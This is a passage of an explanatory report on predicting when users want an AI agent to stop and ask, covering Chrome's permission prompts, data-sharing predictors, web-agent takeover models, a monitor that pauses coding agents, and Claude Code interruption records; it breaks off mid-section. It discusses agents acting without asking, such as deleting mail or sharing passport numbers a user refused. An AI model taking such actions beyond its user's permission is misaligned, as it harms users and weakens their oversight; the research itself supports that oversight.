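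This comparison can't show whether people prefer a rule drawn from the crowd to one drawn from their own history, a preference that would support learning from escalation records. The two groups also saw different prompts, since sites on the list get an icon with no words. Harbach and colleagues think the phrase "Notifications blocked" may itself have made people feel they had lost control, because it suggests a permanent decision. The sites differed as well, and people who saw the quietest prompt were less likely to want the permission in the first place. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to show people the same prompt on the same sites and vary only the reason given.

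### Rounding the record to protect users

Exact rates and counts can single out a person even without a name. Before the model's inputs leave the user's device, Chrome therefore rounds each rate to one decimal place and groups the higher prompt counts into ranges. For example, if someone allowed 3 of 13 requests, Chrome sends a rate of 0.2 and a prompt count of 12 to 14.

Harbach and colleagues found that coarsening the inputs cut the chance of a set of inputs being unique to one user from 2.5% to 0.2%, while Chrome still chose the same prompt in more than 99% of cases. Coarsening gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

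An escalation record would be harder to make less detailed than Chrome's data. Chrome's model needs only rough information about a few habits, such as how often someone blocks notifications. A mail agent's rule may depend on who sent a message or what it was about. Those details can identify people much more easily than a rounded rate can, but removing them could also remove the reason for the refusal.

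### Chrome's later models and automatic revocation

Many of the model's remaining errors came from popular sites. Harbach and colleagues found that even people who often refused requests elsewhere were more likely to accept them on 15 well-known productivity, news and social media sites. The model could not learn this because it did not know which site had made the request. In 2024 Harbach and colleagues planned to add information about each site.

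A later model, which runs on Google's servers, does take the site into account. By October 2025 it could combine the site's address with summaries of the user's past decisions, according to *Permissions Prediction Service (//chrome/browser)*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It works only for people who have agreed to share the addresses of pages they visit. Others can still get predictions from the older kind of model, which runs on their device and needs at least four earlier prompts. If either model fails to make a prediction, Chrome shows the full prompt.

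The project has also built models that assess whether a request makes sense on the page where it appears. They run on the user's device and examine an image of the page, and newer versions also use its text. According to Chromium's *Permissions Prediction Service*, each model produces a relevance score, from very low to very high, which Chrome sends to the server model as another input. The page's contents stay on the device. In October 2025, Chromium's source code had these models switched off by default and set the chance of overriding the server model with a full prompt at 0.3. A relevance score would also be useful for agents, since a user who normally objects to deletions might welcome one while clearing out an inbox.

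In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also start removing permissions that people had already granted. Chrome does this when a site sends many notifications and the user hardly engages with them, according to *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* by Archit Agarwal, a product manager for Chrome. Chrome tells the user when it removes a permission, and the user can restore it or turn the feature off.

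The feature lets a user's lack of interaction override permission they gave earlier. Agarwal reports that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, and that total clicks showed only a minimal change in tests of the feature. But clicks are an incomplete measure of value, because someone can read a delivery update or a weather warning on the screen and have no reason to click it.

Google has continued to make requests easier to ignore. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, July 2026) announced a less intrusive prompt for Chrome 155 that expires if the user does nothing. The user can still turn on the site's notifications later. If people who used to click Block now let the prompt expire, recorded refusals will fall even if no one wants more notifications. Google would have to account for this before comparing new refusal rates with old ones.

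As of August, Chrome had cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026, according to Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*. They describe several measures that work together, including automatically revoking permissions and limiting how many messages disruptive sites can send. The total shows the scale of Google's effort, but not how many of the missing notifications people would have wanted.

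### What happens when the prediction is wrong

When Chrome wrongly quiets a request, the website doesn't get the permission, whereas an agent that wrongly stops asking goes ahead with the action. The Chrome user may miss some notifications or have to type in a location, and can usually fix the mistake later.

Chrome's rule corresponds to the lower of the two thresholds in Horvitz's LookOut, below which the user is so unlikely to say yes that the program should leave them alone. If the chance of a yes is 5%, asking is worthwhile only when the benefit of a wanted action is more than 20 times the burden of the prompt. A three-second prompt would need to offer something worth more than a minute of the user's time. An agent could adopt this part of Chrome's method with little risk. If nearly everyone refuses an offer to unsubscribe them from their newsletters, the agent can stop offering and leave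 the option in a menu.

Chrome's prediction models have no counterpart to the upper threshold, beyond which a program acts without asking. However high the predicted chance that the user will say yes, Chrome still shows the full prompt and waits for an answer. An agent's maker that used the same 95% target to decide which actions to take without asking would be taking a much larger risk. The mail deletion that 3% of users stopped would meet the target, so the agent would delete the mail without asking.

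## Predicting which data a user will let an agent share

Chrome's models handle a few fixed kinds of request, but an agent can ask for almost anything its user has stored, from a playlist to a passport scan, and pass it to any of dozens of tools. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is the most direct test of whether collaborative filtering can predict users' answers to such requests. Wu and colleagues asked people which data they would let an agent share, then trained three predictors on the answers.

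### The scenario study

The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and dropped two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. In one scenario, the user wants last year's tax details and the assistant asks to give the user's Social Security number to a tax tool. Participants could choose to always share the data, never share it, or share or refuse this time and have the assistant ask again next time.

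The study used 65 scenarios and 21 tools in eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Each participant answered 20 permission questions. In five of them, the assistant also requested data that the tool did not need. Every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect the wrong data.

When the data was necessary, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time on average and "never" 10.7%. In the other 55.5% of answers, they told the assistant to ask again. That share was about 61% in finance.

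Wu and colleagues trained and tested their predictors only on the "always" and "never" answers, and excluded anyone who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, of which 5,244 allowed sharing and 2,319 refused it.

The selection gives the predictors clear answers to learn from, but it removes "share it, but ask me next time", the answer that matters most for a stop-and-ask rule. Even if a predictor correctly forecast that a person who gave this answer would say yes next time, the agent would still be wrong to skip the question. The 22 people left out had rarely given a final yes or no, so they may be the ones who most wanted the assistant to ask.

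### How the three predictors work

The collaborative filtering predictor starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each kind of data in its context. A cell records whether the user allowed or refused the request, and the task is to fill in the empty cells. Wu and colleagues did this with a method that He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, designed for recommending things such as books. It works in five steps:

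1. Draw a graph with a point for each user and each request, and link a user to every request they have answered.
2. Give each point an embedding, a list of numbers that training will adjust.
3. Calculate a new embedding for each point from the embeddings of the points linked to it.
4. Repeat step 3 a few times, then average the successive versions.
5. Multiply the user's numbers by the request's numbers, pair by pair, and add up the results. A higher total means that the user is more likely to allow the request.

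In step 3, the new embedding for user u is the sum, over every request i that u has answered, of

e(i) / √(n(u) × n(i)),

where e(i) is the request's current embedding, n(u) is the number of requests the user has answered, and n(i) is the number of users who have answered that request. If a user has answered four requests and 25 people have answered one of them, that request gets a weight of 1/√(4 × 25), or one tenth. The formula for a request is the same with users and requests swapped.

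After one round, a user's embedding reflects the requests they answered. After two rounds, it also reflects other people who answered the same requests. So in the earlier made-up table, the decisions of A and C could influence the prediction for a new user who had also stopped a reply.

The second predictor is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is given only one user's information. Its prompt describes the person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy, then lists their past decisions with the scenario, tool and data involved. The model returns a prediction and a confidence score. Because it takes descriptions in ordinary language as input, it can make predictions about a kind of data that nobody in the record has encountered, which the graph model cannot do.

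The hybrid gives the language model the same prompt plus some of the graph model's recommendations, written out as further examples. Wu and colleagues included only recommendations from the range of scores where the graph model made few errors, which covered 35% of requests. When they included all the recommendations, the hybrid became less accurate.

### Accuracy and coverage

A false grant is a prediction that the user would allow something they refused. A false denial is the opposite. The table gives false grants as a share of all refusals and false denials as a share of all permissions. The last two columns show the results when each predictor decided only the cases in which it was most confident.

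| Predictor | Accuracy on all decisions | False grants | False denials | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

For users who already had a history, adding other people's decisions to it raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 84.4% to 85.1%. False grants fell by 2.7 points, but accuracy and the false-grant rate both varied by more than two points between test runs.

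Other people's decisions were more useful for finding the easy cases. At its strictest setting, the graph model decided more requests than the language model and made fewer mistakes on them. Its score of 95.8% is the highest across the possible settings, so the model would probably score a little lower on new data.

High accuracy required asking users many questions. At 27.3% coverage, the graph model would make about 2,065 of the 7,563 decisions and get about 87 of them wrong. Users would have to make the other 5,500 or so.

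If the hybrid decided everything, 92.8% of its grants would match what the user had said, and about one in 14 would share something the user had said never to share. By the condition pL > c, acting on one of its grants without asking makes sense only if a wrong share is less than about 14 times as bad as a prompt. That may be true for a film preference, but probably not for a bank password.

### Users with no history

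The graph model scored 83.3% on users whose other answers it could learn from. Wu and colleagues divided the questions that users had answered into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The test never included a completely new user, so the result doesn't show whether a maker could serve new users from the records of earlier ones.

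LightGCN's scores would be arbitrary for a user with no recorded decisions. As He and colleagues explain, each user enters the graph only as an ID, which carries no information about the person. Without recorded decisions, the user has no links, so step 3 has nothing to add up, and training has no data for adjusting the user's starting numbers in any particular direction.

Wu and colleagues came closer to a cold start when they varied how much of a user's history the hybrid's prompt contained:

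| Scenarios in the user's history | Accuracy | False grants | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The ranges overlap because each row uses a fixed fraction of a person's history, and some people had more history than others.

With no history, the hybrid was less accurate than a rule that always predicts "allow", which would be right for 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, or 69.3%. But that rule would share every item users had refused to share, while the hybrid would share about three in ten of them. If a wrong share does at least 12% more harm than a wrong refusal, the hybrid does less harm overall. It is therefore better than the simple rule for most sensitive data, but still far too unreliable to act alone.

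Giving the hybrid the user's own answers to between one and four scenarios raised its accuracy by 10.8 points. Most of this gain came from fewer false denials, where the hybrid withheld data the user would have shared. These fell by 13.4 points, while false grants fell by only 5.2. An agent that relaxed its rule after a handful of answers would still wrongly share a quarter of the data its user wanted to keep private.

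Wu and colleagues attribute the 66.9% to what the language model could infer from the person's demographics, experience with AI and privacy concerns, so it does not measure how well other people's decisions predict a newcomer's. A proper test of that would leave each person out of the training data entirely, as Wijesekera and colleagues did for phone permissions.

In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) later used the same survey data to compare the two sources of a first guess. They gave language models a description of each of 200 participants and had the models choose among the original four answers, including the two that tell the assistant to ask again. Given participants' AI experience and privacy attitudes, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer 42.7% of the time, while predicting the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time.

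The comparison slightly favours the most common answer because Flemings and Annavaram included each person's own response when finding it, but one response among dozens would rarely change the result. On this evidence, a maker with a record of other users' decisions should start from the rate at which those users allowed the request rather than from a language model's prediction for the new user. A stronger model may not change this, since model size and reasoning effort made almost no difference in Flemings and Annavaram's tests of models from early 2026.

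A language model's guess is more useful when no record exists. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a language model estimate a new user's trade-offs, for example between the price of a journey and its length. A second model took that estimate as its starting point and then learned from the user's real choices. Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, the starting point was worth about as much as data from six to 40 surveyed users, on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. On accuracy alone, it was worth at most about six users in all but one case.

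None of those choices involved permissions, but the result suggests a sensible order in which an agent's maker could use these methods. A language model could make the first guess when the agent gains a new tool, and the pooled rate could replace it after a few dozen users have made decisions about that tool. Partial pooling would then gradually give more weight to the user's own answers.

### Data on which people disagree

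Wu and colleagues chose collaborative filtering partly because participants gave similar answers. Of the pairs of people who answered the same questions, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. The 60% threshold isn't high, since two people who each allowed 69% of requests at random would agree on about 57% of them.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of data. Wu and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of people's answers. If sharing counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction who share. Its maximum is 0.5, when people split evenly. The standard deviation was 0.125 for music listening history (a split of about 98 to 2), 0.485 for passport documents (about 62 to 38), and 0.498 for account credentials (about 55 to 45).

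Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Many people would consider medical test results as private as a driving licence number, but the standard deviation was only 0.244 for test results (a split of about 94 to 6), compared with 0.489 for licence numbers. People may agree with each other more when the reason for sharing is obvious, such as when a hospital booking tool requests a test result.

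The hybrid was least accurate where people disagreed most. It predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals correctly, but only 59.1% of those about payment details and 63.6% of those about employment details. Most of its mistakes on sensitive data were refusals. It wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have allowed, and two thirds of those for driving licence numbers. These mistakes protect the data, but an agent that silently withheld payment details could not finish an ordinary purchase.

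When users are evenly split, their choices are a poor guide to what one person wants, so the agent has good reason to ask. If nearly half of users refuse to share account credentials, then p is close to 0.5, and the agent should ask whenever a wrong share would be more than about twice as bad as a prompt. The pooled rate can therefore help set a stop-and-ask rule even for requests where it can't predict the answer. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest leaving the most disputed kinds of data out of automatic prediction.

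### Users whom the predictions fit badly

The hybrid predicted perfectly for 12.7% of users. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users it served best, but 69.7% for the 36 people it served worst, also about a fifth of the total. Only 69.2% of its grants for that worst-served group were correct, so roughly three in ten would have shared data the person had refused to share.

Some of this gap is chance, because each person contributed only about 42 decisions on average. If the hybrid had been equally good for everyone, chance alone would have lowered the average of the lowest fifth to about 77%. The remaining seven points or so probably reflect real differences between users.

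A questionnaire about trust in AI, use of AI or concern about privacy would not have identified the worst-served users in advance, because Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the best-served users on any of these. The worst-served users had shorter histories, averaging 9.4 scenarios against 11.7 for the best-served, and their decisions tended to vary more from one domain to another. One person generally shared data about travel, health and the home but refused in finance, shopping and social life. The hybrid was right about this person only 49% of the time, probably because it applied what it had learned in one domain to another where the person felt differently.

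Other people's decisions sometimes made these predictions worse. The graph model's recommendations were 99.5% accurate for the best-served group and 89.5% accurate for the worst-served. The language model almost always followed the correct recommendations but also tended to follow the incorrect ones, even though it had access to the person's own past decisions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a system must filter out unreliable recommendations before they reach the language model. They expect a larger and more varied group of users to help, because more people would then resemble someone in the record.

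More data would probably help users whose tastes are rare, but it may help less with people who decide case by case, because two such people can agree on ten requests and differ on the eleventh. An agent could check these users' own answers for inconsistency and ask more often when it finds any, regardless of the pooled rate.

### Copying people's over-sharing

Like SmarPer, Wu and colleagues' predictors can repeat their users' mistakes. The researchers had listed the data each tool needed, so they could count how often participants shared more than necessary. Only 3% of participants never did so. Participants over-shared the name of a workspace, which they may not have recognised as unnecessary, in 88.9% of cases.

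Participants also said which data they thought the assistant would need. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Wu and colleagues describe the higher rate as people trusting an agent that wrongly presents data as needed. But that rate is based on what participants believed, whatever the reason, so it can include people who made the mistake without the agent's influence.

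If nine in ten people share a workspace name that the tool doesn't need, collaborative filtering will recommend that the next user share it too, and that recommendation will usually count as correct in the test. Not all of this sharing was a mistake, since someone may know that a tool doesn't need their workspace name and not mind sharing it. People could also have been careless because the scenarios were imaginary and no real passport numbers were at risk, though the researchers tried to make them more careful by asking about privacy first.

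A maker could have the agent consider what the tool needs separately from what the user is willing to share. The agent would first check which data the tool requires for the task and withhold the rest. For the required data, it would then use the pooled rate and the user's history to decide whether to ask. It would no longer have to rely on past decisions to determine whether a tool requires the data, a technical question most users can't judge.

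The assistant's mistakes also changed what people chose. When it asked for some unnecessary data, the share of participants who used "never share" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%, and the share who used "always share" at least once fell from about 83% to 74%. This is another reason to let refusals expire if users made them when the agent was new and error-prone.

### Limits on automatic decisions

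Wu and colleagues call their system a proof of concept. They propose that it decide only when it is confident and leave other cases to the user, with stricter limits for some people or domains. They also want users to be able to revoke permissions and correct the assistant, since preferences change and some situations may be impossible to predict.

An agent also needs to be careful when it generalizes from a user's corrections. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes Janus, a system that turns one decision into a broader rule. In its tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Users could instead write down their preferences in advance, an approach that *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested with requests from phone apps.

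Feedback will also correct wrongful refusals to share data more readily than wrongful sharing. If the assistant wrongly withholds a card number, the purchase fails and the user finds out. If it wrongly shares a passport number, the booking still goes through, and the user may never learn that the airline's partner has the number. The record would then include a correction for the refusal but not for the leak.

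Wu and colleagues limited their work to data and say that an agent's actions in the world need separate treatment. Their predictors don't use information about whether the user can undo an action, and a rule for deleting mail would need that information.

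## Predicting when users take over from a web agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the February 2026 study in which people overrode an agent's choice of toothpaste, trained models to predict when users would interrupt a web agent partway through a task and carry on by hand. Because the study recorded people interrupting an agent at work, its data are closer to an escalation record than those from permission studies such as Wu and colleagues', which predicted which data people would let an agent share.

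### Twenty people and 400 tasks

The researchers' dataset, CowCorpus, covers 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. Ten of the tasks were standard, and each person chose the other ten, such as looking up a fact, comparing prices or scheduling a meeting. Across the 400 task runs, the agent took 2,748 steps and people took 1,476, about 35% of the total.

The agent was CowPilot, a Chrome extension. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to propose each action, such as clicking a button, and highlighted the action on the page. The user could let the agent go ahead, pause it, or take over and hand control back later. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of the same software in which the agent took 84.8% of the steps. The share of steps people take themselves can therefore vary a good deal between studies.

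A takeover gives more information than a refusal because the log also records what the user did instead. If the agent was about to book a morning flight and the user took over and booked an evening one, it is fairly clear that the user objected to the departure time.

The sample was narrow. Participants were 20 to 30 years old, nearly all used AI a few times a day, and they received 50 cents per task. They could attempt each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. This gave them control over their data, but the worst runs may be missing. An agent maker that let users choose which logs to share could also miss its users' worst runs.

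Participants also had to watch the agent. On a standard task, the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the user's actions took 23.9 seconds. Someone who leaves an agent running in the background would probably take over less often, even if it made the same mistakes.

### Why people took over

People had several reasons for stepping in, and they call for different remedies.

| Reason for the takeover | Example | What would have helped |
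|---|---|---|
| The agent made an error | It clicked the wrong element or got stuck in a loop | A more capable agent |
| The agent broke an unstated preference | It picked the wrong brand | A question before the choice |
| The agent could not handle the page | It met a faulty dropdown, a page that failed to load, or a captcha (a test meant to keep programs out) | A request for help |
| The user feared a mistake | The next action might be impossible to undo | A request for confirmation |

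Only takeovers caused by an unstated preference or a feared mistake call for a stop-and-ask rule. A user who takes over to solve a captcha still wants the agent to continue. Asking permission wouldn't prevent a wrong click, since the user would approve the click the agent meant to make.

A takeover rate that combines these reasons can mislead an agent's maker. Suppose users take over 100 times at the payment page of an online shop, 85 times because the agent can't use the address menu and 15 times because they don't want the purchase. The maker might conclude that users want to approve purchases. If it then fixes the menu, takeovers will fall by 85%, and the maker might decide that users no longer mind the agent buying without approval, even though they still take over 15 times because they don't want the purchase.

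Takeovers from fear of a mistake are especially useful because they provide evidence about L, the loss from an unwanted action, which most of an escalation record does not. The researchers found that people stopped the agent in advance to avoid mistakes, especially ones they could not recover from. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. These stops therefore reflect both how bad a mistake would be and how much the user has come to distrust the agent.

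Research on robots suggests that a model trained on takeovers may mostly learn to recognise when an agent is stuck. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared ways to predict when people supervising a robot would step in. A model based on poor actions was right in 11.4% of its predictions, compared with 8.4% for random guessing. A model based on a recent lack of progress did better than both. A web agent could use such a model to decide when to offer its user help, but the model might give no warning before an unwanted purchase that was going smoothly.

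Some takeovers show where an agent should have asked the user. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers intervened mainly when a coding agent strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction, and they wanted it to check in at similar points.

### The prediction task and the Perfect Timing Score

At each step t, the model receives the history h(t), which lists what the agent and the user have done so far, and the current page s(t), as a screenshot and a text outline of the page's elements. It returns y(t) = 1 if it predicts that the user will intervene and y(t) = 0 otherwise.

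The researchers excluded users who never intervened, which left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. Users took over at 37 of the test steps, or 14.7%. A program that always predicted no takeover would therefore be right 85.3% of the time.

The F1 score gives no credit for that. If P is the share of predicted takeovers that really happened (precision) and R is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted (recall), then

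F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that never predicts a takeover has an F1 of 0. One that predicts a takeover at every step has a precision of 0.147 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.257.

F1 penalizes a prediction one step early as much as one ten steps early, so the researchers also used a Perfect Timing Score. This score is highest when the predicted takeover step, t̂, equals the actual step, t*, and falls as the gap between them widens, at a rate set by a constant, α. If a user takes over at step 7, a prediction of step 6 scores higher than a prediction of step 2, and a model that predicts no takeover scores zero. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across the range of α values the researchers tried.

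### What training on takeovers added

The researchers tuned two open models, Google's Gemma 27B and the smaller LLaVA 8B, on CowCorpus and compared them with commercial models not tuned on it. The table's counts of steps flagged and takeovers caught are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Predictor | Steps flagged, of 251 | Takeovers caught, of 37 | Accuracy | F1 for takeovers | Perfect Timing Score |
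|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict a takeover | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict a takeover | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, tuned | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| LLaVA 8B, tuned | 17 | 8 | 81.7% | 0.296 | 0.201 |

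The best tuned model, Gemma, had the same accuracy as a baseline that never predicts a takeover, because it correctly predicted eight takeovers but also raised eight false alarms.

In the study's main result, tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3% and LLaVA's from 18.3% to 81.7%, gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. Before tuning, Gemma predicted a takeover at roughly 220 of the 251 steps, so most of its improvement came from learning that takeovers are uncommon. A program that never predicted a takeover would have been as accurate as the tuned Gemma.

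Tuning made the warnings more reliable. Half of the tuned Gemma model's warnings were correct, compared with 12 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 67. An agent using the tuned model would interrupt its user about a quarter as often as one using Claude, but it would catch four fewer takeovers.

Flagging every step scores an F1 of 0.257, so the advantage in F1 is smaller than a comparison with zero suggests. The tuned Gemma's lead over Claude in timing, 0.303 to 0.293, is too small to mean much with only 37 takeovers. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two worked examples and let it reason before answering, its F1 reached 0.318, above the tuned Gemma's, but its timing score fell to 0.243. Claude's timing score also fell, to 0.164, when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that stepping in is often an intuitive reaction, and that making a model justify its prediction delays its warning until too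 late.

A missed takeover matters more than these averages show. At the 235 steps where the tuned Gemma predicted no takeover, users took over 29 times, or about 12%. If every takeover were an objection, the condition pL > c would let an agent act without asking at these steps only when an unwanted action was less than about eight times as bad as a prompt. The real rate of objection is lower, since some of those users were just dealing with a captcha or a misplaced click. But the model doesn't distinguish between kinds of takeover, so we can't tell from its output how much lower.

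Like Wu and colleagues' test, this one does not show how well the models handle cold start, when they have no earlier data on a user. The researchers kept each task run entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they did not split the data by user, so the models could learn from other runs by the users they were tested on.

### Four styles of supervision

The researchers also asked whether people supervise agents in different ways. They measured how often each of the 20 participants stepped in, how much they then did, how far into the task they stepped in, and how often control went back to the agent. An algorithm sorted the participants into four groups.

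"Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often, also fairly late, and passed control back and forth. "Collaborative" users intervened earlier, briefly and selectively, and consistently returned control to the agent. "Hands-off" users let the agent complete most tasks from start to finish. The four groups average five people each, 20 in total, so they are stronger evidence that people differ than that there are exactly four styles.

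These styles describe how someone supervises an agent, not what that person would refuse. A hands-on user may be impatient with a slow agent but relaxed about purchases. A hands-off user may care a lot about purchases but trust the agent, or may not be watching. An agent would have to learn what a user would refuse some other way, such as from that user's own corrections.

The hands-off group had no takeovers in the data, so the researchers left it out of both training and testing. That makes sense for a study of when people intervene, but it gives an agent's maker a biased record, much as the LBE study did by keeping only people who had changed a setting. The record makes takeovers look more common than they are among all users, and the test can't measure how many needless prompts a hands-off person would get. On the first day, an agent can't tell whether a new user belongs to that group.

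For the other three groups, the researchers trained the tuned LLaVA model further on each group's data. The hands-on and collaborative models each did best on their own group, but the hands-on model did better on takeover users than the takeover model did. The takeover group's data had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, while the hands-on group's had 37 in 296.

The researchers conclude that people who give little feedback could benefit from a model trained on people who intervene often, because frequent interventions show more clearly where the agent goes wrong. This is encouraging for the proposal to learn from other users' records, since training on the other group's data worked better than training on the group's own. But the result is based on a handful of interventions. Wrong clicks and broken menus are also much the same for everyone, so what a model learns about them is the most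 likely to apply to other groups. What it learns about preferences on spending or privacy may apply less well.

### The live test of PlowPilot

The researchers then built the tuned models into PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot with the same underlying agent. PlowPilot prompts the user only when its model predicts a likely takeover, whereas CowPilot showed the user every proposed action. In a live test with 16 people, users rated PlowPilot's usefulness 36.8% higher, which is about the same as a rise from 4 to 5.5 on the study's seven-point scale.

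An earlier version of the paper reports a smaller test in more detail. The researchers invited all 20 original participants back, and four accepted. Each did another 20 tasks with a model tuned for their group. PlowPilot's average ratings on six questions were 26.5% higher than CowPilot's. Agreement that the agent had saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25, and users gave PlowPilot 5.75 for not interrupting them unnecessarily.

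In that test, the people who came back may have been the ones who liked the agent most, and they had already practised on 20 tasks with it. No group repeated the tasks with the old version, so the test could not separate the effect of the new model from that of practice. A sample of 16 is better but still small.

Adding more participants would not settle whether the timing of the prompts helped. Before it was tuned for separate groups, the LLaVA model flagged only 17 of 251 steps, about 7%. An agent that checks one step in 15 instead of every step will seem faster and less annoying, even if it chooses the steps badly. To measure the value of prediction, the researchers could have compared PlowPilot with a version that prompted equally often at random, or with one that followed a simple rule such as asking before every purchase.

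Ratings also favour an agent that stays quiet, because they leave out unwanted actions the user never noticed. A fuller test would count those actions and record how hard they were to undo.

### Newer models and broader records

GPT-4o was already an old model when the CowCorpus study appeared, and newer agents won't fail at the same steps. Recorded coding sessions have the same problem. A user's objection that an agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if a new agent waits. To address this, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, had a language model infer from each recording what the user wanted and what had prompted each request, then used those inferences to simulate the user's replies to a different agent.

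The test replayed 89 real sessions in which a user had pushed back, with a simulated user in place of the real one. In each session, one agent was told to repeat the actions the user had disliked and another was told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, on a score that combined finishing the work with needing fewer messages from the user. A developer could use the same approach to try out a stop-and-ask rule on old records before releasing it. However, the simulated users are still imperfect, and in 52% of replays they asked for work that the real user had never requested.

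Data from a wider range of people suggest that rejections remain hard to predict even for current models. In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals in 40 occupations for 115 hours as they used AI agents for their own work. Two annotators labelled 692 of the agents' contributions and found that people adopted 65.9% as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. The full-screen recordings also captured changes made in other programs, such as an architect redrawing an agent's floor plan in design software. Those changes would not appear in an agent's own log, but few people would let a company record their entire screen.

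Hayati and colleagues asked several models to predict how people would respond to each contribution. Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 0.492 averaged over the three types of response, and GPT-6 Astra, which they tested on about half of the cases, had 0.513. Always predicting adoption scored 0.265. On rejections alone, Claude scored 0.250 and GPT-6 Astra 0.235, while always predicting rejection would score about 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the contributions that people rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not consistently help. None of the models had trained on these records, so the result shows only that general ability is a poor substitute for evidence about users.

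Models can learn to predict interventions aimed at preventing failure much more accurately than user takeovers. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes HiSentinel, a small model that checks a coding agent's next action and allows it, redirects the agent or pauses it. Its F1 for interventions was 0.79. Its training labels came from a larger model that had access to each run's outcome, not from people taking over. HiSentinel therefore learned which actions lead to failed work, but not which successful actions a user would have refused. On one set of coding problems, it raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 44%.

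Even a reliable forecast of failure doesn't show whether stepping in will help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested this on 300 simulated household tasks, in which a controller could hand the work from one AI agent to another model. A controller that handed over whenever failure seemed likely did so in 48% of tasks, and 37% of tasks succeeded. Another trained controller handed over in 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. The same distinction applies when an agent decides whether to ask a person. A user may be very likely to take over at a captcha, but asking for permission beforehand would only add a delay.

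## What Claude Code's approval and interruption records led to

The records of web agents came from a few dozen people. Anthropic has far more data because many people use its coding agent, Claude Code, to edit files and run commands on their computers. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before most of those actions, so Anthropic could count what people approved, refused and interrupted. Anthropic then replaced most of the questions with an automatic check, called auto mode, rather than fitting a new stop-and-ask rule to those counts. Auto mode's rules depend mainly on how much harm an action could do.

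### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

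As people gain experience, they approve fewer steps individually, which suggests that they trust the agent more, but they also interrupt it more often, which seems to suggest the opposite. Anthropic attributes both to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs redirecting.

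The comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings encouraged new users to approve each step.

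A pooled interruption rate depends on which users are in the record. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose established users interrupted 9% of their turns and newcomers interrupted 5% of theirs. If newcomers came to account for half of all turns, the pooled rate would fall to 7% without anyone changing their behaviour, and the maker might think the agent had improved.

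Anthropic also had a Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

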